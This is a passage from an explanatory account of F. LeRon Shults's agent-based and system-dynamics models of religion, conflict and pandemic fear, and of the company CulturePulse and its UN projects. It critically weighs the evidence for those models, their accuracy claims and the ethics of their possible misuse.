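The team had much better data for the recent past. *Forecasting Changes in Religiosity and Existential Security with an Agent-Based Model* (Gore, Lemos and colleagues, 2018) used the International Social Survey Programme, which asked people in many countries about religion in 1991, 1998 and 2008. Carlos Lemos, a researcher at Agder, and others reduced 31 questions to four measures: religious upbringing, religious practice, supernatural beliefs and belief in God. "Existential security" means how far a society provides for people's economic and other basic needs. The researchers measured it with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income.

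Each simulated country has 5,000 agents, and each agent takes its education and religious scores from a randomly chosen survey respondent. It also gets a random level of insecurity and about 135 social ties, which are stronger with agents of similar education. One step of the simulation stands for a week. At each step, the agent's religious practice and insecurity shift toward the weighted average of its network according to this formula:

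new value = (own value)^β × (network average)^(1 − β)

The fitted value of β is 0.00094. With this value, the printed formula makes agents discard almost all of their own past every week. For example, an agent at 0.60 whose network averages 0.40 would drop at once to about 0.40. The gradual changes that the researchers report make sense only if the exponents are swapped, which would move the agent to about 0.5998, so the printed version is probably a mistake.

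Changes in practice then alter the agent's supernatural beliefs and belief in God, according to equations estimated from the survey. The country's security level moves toward the share of agents whose insecurity is below that level.

The researchers tuned the model on 11 countries using changes between 1991 and 1998, then started it from the 1998 survey and compared its forecasts with the 2008 results. They repeated the test on 11 countries not used for tuning. For security, they used the nearest available dates, which were 1990, 2000 and 2010. They compared the model with two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and a linear regression that predicted each quantity from its own current level. The table gives typical errors, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the model and for whichever simple method did better in each case.

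| | Tuned countries: simple method | Tuned countries: agent-based model | New countries: simple method | New countries: agent-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious practice | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Supernatural beliefs | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Belief in God | 0.037 | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.033 |
| Existential security | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.011 |

In the countries it was tuned on, the model beat the better simple method in 32 of 44 comparisons, a statistically significant result. In the new countries it did so in 21 of 44, which was not significant. Nine of those 21 were for security, and only 12, out of 33 comparisons, were for the three religious measures.

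In *The Atlantic*'s *Artificial Intelligence Shows Why Atheism Is Unpopular* (2018), Shults said the team had predicted changes in belief and attendance, in some cases "up to three times more accurately than linear regression analysis." Among the average forecasts, the threefold improvement was for existential security. For average belief in God, the error was about a quarter smaller than the regression's in the countries used to tune the model and about a tenth smaller in the new countries.

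Neil Johnson, a physicist who models extremism, told the magazine that the work was useful and important but that the strength of its claims surprised him, since linear regression "is not very powerful for prediction." His criticism is consistent with the team's own results, in which the regression predicted religious practice and supernatural beliefs less accurately than assuming no change. Johnson would rather call the model's output an opinion, like a doctor's, than a prediction. Gore and his colleagues had conceded in the paper that both rival methods were simple. They offered their model as a benchmark for others to beat and warned against generalizing the results to other countries or years.

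The forecasts also cannot show whether religious practice shapes belief or the reverse. Of 588 possible arrangements of the four religious measures, four fitted the survey data equally well, and the researchers chose one because it agreed with existing theory.

The evidence on security is even weaker. The agents' insecurity levels start spread evenly between 0 and 1, and contact with other agents pulls them toward the middle. Security therefore rises in any country that starts above 0.5 and falls in any that starts below it, whatever happens to its economy. The researchers admit that this is wrong for many poorer countries, where security in fact rose. In the simulations, belief in God fell by almost exactly as much as security increased. They found this striking because they had not programmed it. But the update rules they describe include no step that makes a more secure agent less religious,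 so the match can't show that security causes disbelief.

### What it takes for a society to become secular

Security does have a causal role in another of the team's models, FOREST (Future of Religion and Secular Transitions), a system-dynamics model that combines six theories of secularization. In it, most people give up supernatural explanations only when four conditions hold together: existential security, freedom to believe or not, acceptance of diversity, and widespread education in the sciences and humanities. If one is missing, the change slows. Wildman used this to explain why the United States has secularized more slowly than Western Europe, pointing to local control of schools and political hostility to pluralism.

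In the model, a secular society is stable once it exists but easier to disrupt than a religious one, according to the Center for Mind and Culture. Wildman told Nautilus that even Scandinavia could become religious again after a severe shock, such as a war or a failure of the food supply, because "every generation is born supernaturalists."

Wildman worried that someone could use such findings to block secularization by removing one of its conditions. Johnson thought this overstated the power of the models. Removing one factor might reliably slow secularization in the simulation, he said, but "that's a cartoon of the real world," where the parts may connect differently. His objection applies equally to Wildman's explanation of the United States. The model shows that weak pluralism could slow secularization if the six theories are right and fit together as the team supposes, but it can't show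 that those assumptions are true.

Wildman's general defense of simulation is more modest. He grants that no computer can express the peace someone feels during a ritual, and says modelers should limit their ambitions. For him, the main benefit is that scholars have to state their theories precisely enough to combine them. Some sociologists, for instance, explain religious change by the supply of lively churches, and others by people's demand for religion. A single model can include both explanations and then be tested against data.

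*Modeling Religion* (Wildman and Shults, 2024) brought this work together in a book about religion's part in three transformations: the Neolithic turn to farming, the Axial Age and the rise of modern secular societies. The Axial Age is the period in the first millennium BCE when monotheism and other lasting religious ideas emerged. The team had built a system-dynamics model of each transition, in which people shift from preferring one form of civilization to preferring the next. Religion helps hold the first towns together in the Neolithic model, but in the modern one people can cooperate without shared belief in supernatural agents.

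In the foreword to *Modeling Religion*, the sociologist David Voas describes Shults and Wildman as polymaths. Diallo praised the book as the founding of a new field. Diallo helped to build the models, and Voas has worked with Shults and Wildman on later ones, so neither assessment is independent. Carles Salazar (2025) reviewed the book for the *Journal of Contemporary Religion*.

Treating the three transitions together makes the argument easier to examine, but the evidence for them is very uneven. Surveys can show whether belief falls as countries become richer and better educated, and whether it recovers after a disaster. Nobody can collect such data for the Neolithic or the Axial Age, so accurate forecasts of modern belief would only indirectly support the account of the two earlier transitions.

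## The modeling center in Kristiansand and simulation for policy

### From a religion project to a research group

The models that Shults's team built for MODRN soon covered more than religion. The University of Agder's *Sosial simulering*, a summary of the project, lists work on bullying, violent extremism and the integration of minorities in a Western city. Ivan Puga-Gonzalez co-wrote several of these papers and remains one of Shults's most regular collaborators.

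The Center for Modeling Social Systems, a research group in Kristiansand, grew out of this work. The Center for Mind and Culture dates it only to "soon after" MODRN. It now belongs to NORCE, a research institute that came out of a 2017 merger and, according to Wikipedia's *Norwegian Research Centre*, had the University of Agder among its first owners. The center had joined NORCE by July 2020, when it began a COVID-19 project there. Puga-Gonzalez, Patrycja Antosz, Timo Szczepanska and Roger Normann have worked on its models, and Justin Lane has been a research fellow.

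NORCE's 2025 job advertisement *Researcher/Senior Researcher* describes a group that prefers agent-based models and builds them with policy professionals. The new employee would work mainly on programming, user interfaces and data visualization. The advertisement also states the center's ambition: "Our aim is that one day MIT is going to want to be us."

Biographies give different titles for Shults's position at the center. The publisher's author note for Lane and Shults's *The Computational Science of Religion* (2022), a survey of methods for modeling religion, lists him as the center's director. An undated biography on the website Mythos, probably from the early 2020s, calls him scientific director. A reposted copy of his CV, *Leron shults biography*, which includes a paper from December 2024, lists him as a research professor. Another Mythos page, dated 2026 and apparently written by Lane,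 still calls him "founder and director."

Most likely, Shults founded the center, was directing it in 2022 and had become a research professor there by about the end of 2024. By 2025 he had moved within Agder to the Institute for Global Development and Social Planning. In 2026 he is also a professor at Agder and chief research officer of CulturePulse, a company he and Lane co-founded.

### Refugees in the Netherlands

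One of the first models that was not about religion dealt with the refugee crisis in the Netherlands. Ross Gore, Shults and four colleagues, among them Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken and Frank Dignum, presented it at a simulation conference in 2019 and published a journal article on it in 2020. They combined agent-based modeling with value-sensitive design, a method in which designers ask what matters to the people a technology will affect and build it around the answers.

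In a hypothetical case, a planner who counts only beds and costs might send each new arrival to the cheapest available place. That could separate relatives, or put several hundred people in a village whose residents had no say. A value-sensitive model has to represent family ties and local consent as well as costs before anyone uses it to compare plans.

A simulation that includes these values can show officials what they would probably give up with each choice, but officials still have to decide which values should take priority. Lane faced this problem in separate work with Syrian refugees on the Greek island of Lesbos, which he described in *Can AI Help Us Stop World Conflicts?* in The Recursive. He found that small steps, such as making people aware of key moral differences, could help refugees settle into a host community. But any plan that was best for one value sacrificed something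 on another, and he concluded that "there is no perfect" when several cultures have to live together in a crisis.

### Fear during the pandemic

The Research Council of Norway funded the center's COVID-19 project, EmotiCon, from July 2020 to December 2021, and Shults led it. The name is short for "emotional contagion," the spread of feelings from person to person. The project aimed to predict and prevent the spread of misinformation and fear during an epidemic.

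In the team's terror management model, agents became afraid only when they met a hazard. In a pandemic, people can also catch fear from one another, including from people they know only online, so a model has to track who influences whom as well as who is in danger.

Antosz, Puga-Gonzalez, Shults and Szczepanska later published HUM-e, an agent architecture (the set of variables and rules each agent has) for decisions made in frightening situations. It has emotional and social parts as well as a cognitive one. Many older models use "rational actors", who only weigh costs against benefits. In *Sustainable Altruism*, Shults, Lane and colleagues (2025) say that such unrealistic agents are one reason social scientists and officials hesitate to trust simulations.

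Each emotion or social tie added to make agents more realistic needs a numerical value, and modelers often have to guess some of these values. The EmotiCon team addressed this problem in a paper that documents the model's use of data according to a published standard for rigor and transparency. Readers can use such a record to check which parts of a model rest on evidence and which are guesses, though the guesses may still be wrong.

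Shults kept working on the pandemic after EmotiCon ended. He studied vaccine hesitancy in the United Kingdom with Josh Bullock and Lane (2022), and published an agent-based model of how values affect pandemic management with Wildman and George Hodulik (2024). The center's later EU-funded projects deal with climate change, algae farming and food waste, and include a simulation of waste at a hotel dinner buffet.

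### CulturePulse and the Northern Ireland model

CulturePulse, which has addresses in Bratislava and Delaware, sells this kind of modeling. It was active in May 2025, when Shults, Lane and Michael Gantley listed it as an affiliation, and Lane's 2026 page describes its research in the present tense.

The company analyzes news and social media for signs of what people in a region value, believe and feel. It also builds "digital twins," simulated populations meant to resemble real ones. Lane told The Recursive that the news analysis can show peacekeepers whether an area is "heating up" or "cooling down." Officials can try out a policy on the digital twin before imposing it on real people.

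Part of the scientific case for this comes from an earlier model of religious violence called MERV. Its agents belong to two groups and follow rules taken from terror management theory and from research on how people identify with groups. According to Shults and colleagues, MERV reproduced the escalation of violence in both the three-decade Troubles in Northern Ireland and the three-day Gujarat riots in India with over 98% accuracy. Fitting both conflicts with one set of rules is impressive, but the modelers already knew how each had gone, which made the task easier than forecasting.

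In 2022 and 2023 the team built a new model of Northern Ireland for a project on forgiveness at the Woolf Institute in Cambridge. They spoke with former combatants from both sides and with people who had taken part in the Good Friday Agreement, which ended most of the fighting in 1998. Shults calls this participatory modeling, in which people who know a conflict help decide what goes into the model and whether its behavior makes sense.

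The published accounts of what the model found are hard to combine. In *Employing Multi-Agent AI to Model Conflict and Cooperation in Northern Ireland*, O'Lone, Gantley and colleagues (2024) name fairness and sadness as the main drivers of cooperation, and anxiety and perceived moral authority as the main drivers of conflict. In 2025, Shults and colleagues wrote that the two best predictors of conflict were the number of values under discussion and how far the two groups' beliefs about those values differed. They suggested that peacebuilders encourage discussion of more values, so that less depends on the few that each side holds sacred.

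Both accounts may be right, since one mostly concerns feelings and the other concerns public debate. But an official following the first would try to calm people's anxiety, while an official following the second would try to widen the range of things people argue about, which could make some of them more anxious.

*Simulating Sustainable Societies* (2024), a background paper for the UN Development Programme's *Human Development Report*, says that CulturePulse's models identified the main drivers of conflict and cooperation in Northern Ireland, the Balkans and South Sudan. Shults's CV says he wrote the paper with Lane and Katherine O'Lone. It is therefore not an outside assessment of the method, though it does show that the UN was interested in it.

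### The UN projects

CulturePulse's best-known contract, with the UNDP's program for the Palestinian people, was to build a "Palestine-Israel Virtual Outlook Tool," or PIVOT. Work began in August 2023, two months before the Hamas attack of October 7 and the war in Gaza. Shults and colleagues say they visited communities affected by the conflict and received advice throughout the project from UNDP staff and members of Palestinian and Israeli civil society organizations. They describe the result as a prototype for finding ways to make the Palestinian people more resilient. Shults's CV lists a final report dated December 18, 2023.

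The UNDP described the project less enthusiastically. In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Can AI bring peace to the Middle East?* (2024), a spokesperson said the agency had hired CulturePulse for services worth $113,000 under a contract that ended in December 2023. The spokesperson called the work an "exploratory exercise," said the war had kept the analysis from progressing, and denied that the agency had used CulturePulse's technology. The reporters found no record of the project on the UNDP's transparency portal, and CulturePulse did not answer their repeated requests to discuss its products.

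These accounts are compatible if the team delivered a prototype and a report that the UNDP never used. In 2025 Shults and his colleagues added that other parties trying to resolve the conflict were using "more advanced digital twins" informed by PIVOT. They did not name those parties, so outsiders cannot tell what the models have contributed.

The second UNDP project, in Bosnia and Herzegovina, ran from October 2023 to June 2024, according to Shults's CV. The country has remained deeply divided along ethnic lines since the war of 1992–1995. The team modeled the causes and effects of "horizontal" trust between groups and "vertical" trust between the population and its institutions. The distinction is useful because people may trust their neighbors from another group but not the courts, and a policy that repairs one kind of trust may do nothing for the other.

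A core group of experts helped build the Bosnian model, and a wider board of academics, civil society groups and UN agencies advised them. CulturePulse completed a final report in August 2024, and the UNDP held a webinar on some of the outcomes. Shults and his colleagues say they cannot publish the details of either UN model for security and privacy reasons. That is understandable in places where taking part could put someone at risk, but other researchers therefore cannot rerun the models or look for mistakes.

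### Can software measure what people feel?

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that one of CulturePulse's founders has claimed its model is 95% accurate in "managing future outcomes by predicting human ..." That figure means little unless we know which outcomes it covers. If violence escalated in one week out of twenty, for example, a program that forecast calm every week would be right 95% of the time but miss every escalation.

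DailyAI, a small trade site, asked whether a method for modeling marketing audiences would work "where people are killing each other." Lane thought it would, and said the model had accurately predicted how tensions in Northern Ireland would escalate over Brexit in 2019. A list of dated forecasts, including those that failed, would be better evidence than a single success.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, rejects the idea of reading people's inner states from their language. "It's pseudoscience," she told the Bureau. Even if a program could recognize markers of emotion in a text, she argued, those markers would not show what the writer felt. She also warned that people trust automated systems too readily and make serious decisions based on them.

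Gebru was speaking about language-processing software, so her objection applies most directly to CulturePulse's analysis of news and social media. It does not show that the rules in an agent-based model are wrong. But if the software misreads the emotions that a digital twin starts from, good rules will not correct the error. The news also overrepresents some people. In a region at war, journalists may be unable to work and residents may be afraid to say what they think.

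In the 2025 paper, Shults and his colleagues say that multi-agent models, his own kind of AI, may be a more promising route to peace than language models. They argue that human intelligence and language are "embodied and embedded" in relationships and surroundings, and multi-agent models represent those relationships. This argument supports including social networks in a model, but it distinguishes the two technologies less than they suggest, because simulated agents have no bodies either. An agent's anxiety is a number that changes according to rules someone wrote. The clearer advantage of a multi-agent model is that critics can inspect those rules if the modelers publish them.

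### Whose values, and who may use the model?

Shults has discussed the ethics of simulation since at least 2018, when he appeared on a conference panel with Wildman and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. In *Minding morality*, Diallo, Shults and Wildman argue that a model made for public policy has to include the moral life of the society it represents. Otherwise, officials may misjudge how people will respond. For example, a rule that seems efficient can fail because people think it is unfair.

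*Simulation, Science, and Stakeholders* (2023) develops this into a method that Shults calls "human simulation." Computer scientists build the model with subject experts, policy professionals and people with a stake in the problem. These participants help analyze the problem and design solutions, so they can challenge both.

The 2025 paper recommends that modelers give simulated people the mixed motives of real people, who often care for their own group at the expense of others. It also recommends that modelers look for the same biases in themselves and find out what the people who will use a model want from it. Shults and his colleagues ask who takes part in modeling and whose views are missing. They also cite the view that refusing to use these methods on serious problems could itself be unethical.

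The second recommendation applies to Shults as much as to anyone. He regards religion as maladaptive in many modern settings, and the 2025 paper links concern for all of humanity to being less religious and living in a secular society. In *Human Simulation and Sustainability*, Wildman and Shults had already called for more explicit conversations about the value of naturalism and secularism in planning for sustainable development. He deserves credit for this openness, but in a place like Bosnia, where religion and ethnic identity are closely tied, advisers would still need to check whether a model treats religious loyalty as an obstacle to trust because of evidence or because its makers expected this.

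Shults and his colleagues accept that a model for preventing conflict could help someone cause it, and compare the danger to that of nuclear power and genetic engineering. Lane has compared AI to a gun, which can save lives or be used for an atrocity. The Northern Ireland findings could easily be misused in this way. If discussing more values makes conflict less likely, someone who wanted conflict could try to narrow public debate to the one or two questions on which neither side will compromise.

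Under the proposed safeguard, participants mostly talk, stating their assumptions and aims and discussing their disagreements. This suits an academic project in which everyone can read the model and is free to leave. It protects less well in commercial work, where the client pays and may want secrecy. Shults's CV includes a project from 2022 to 2024 on anticipating social unrest from social media, which CulturePulse facilitated and an anonymous agency funded. People outside such a project cannot ask the funder how it intends to use the results.

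Shults and his colleagues write that everyone they have worked with embraces ideals such as human rights and peace. That statement describes past partners but doesn't set a rule for turning away future ones. The Palestinians and Israelis who advised the PIVOT team agreed to help with a UNDP project, but the later digital twins serve other parties. The three recommendations do not cover whether the original advisers should have a say in such reuse.

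Marketing raises a related difficulty, because the people whose behavior a company wants to predict are rarely involved in the modeling. Mythos lists a tool called Pythia under Shults's name, which models online communities to predict a message's "reach, influence, and conversion." Conversion here means getting people to do what the sender wants, such as buying a product. The 2025 paper says modelers should empower people rather than manipulate them, but a client who pays for conversions has a reason to ignore the difference.

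An independent board that could refuse clients would be a stronger safeguard, as would a contract that barred reuse of the model without the consent of those who helped build it. Shults and his colleagues call for long-term studies that compare a simulation's predictions with what happens after a policy takes effect, a check that could work even for confidential projects. CulturePulse could deposit its forecasts with a third party before the events and publish how accurate they were afterward, without revealing who had advised it or how the model worked.
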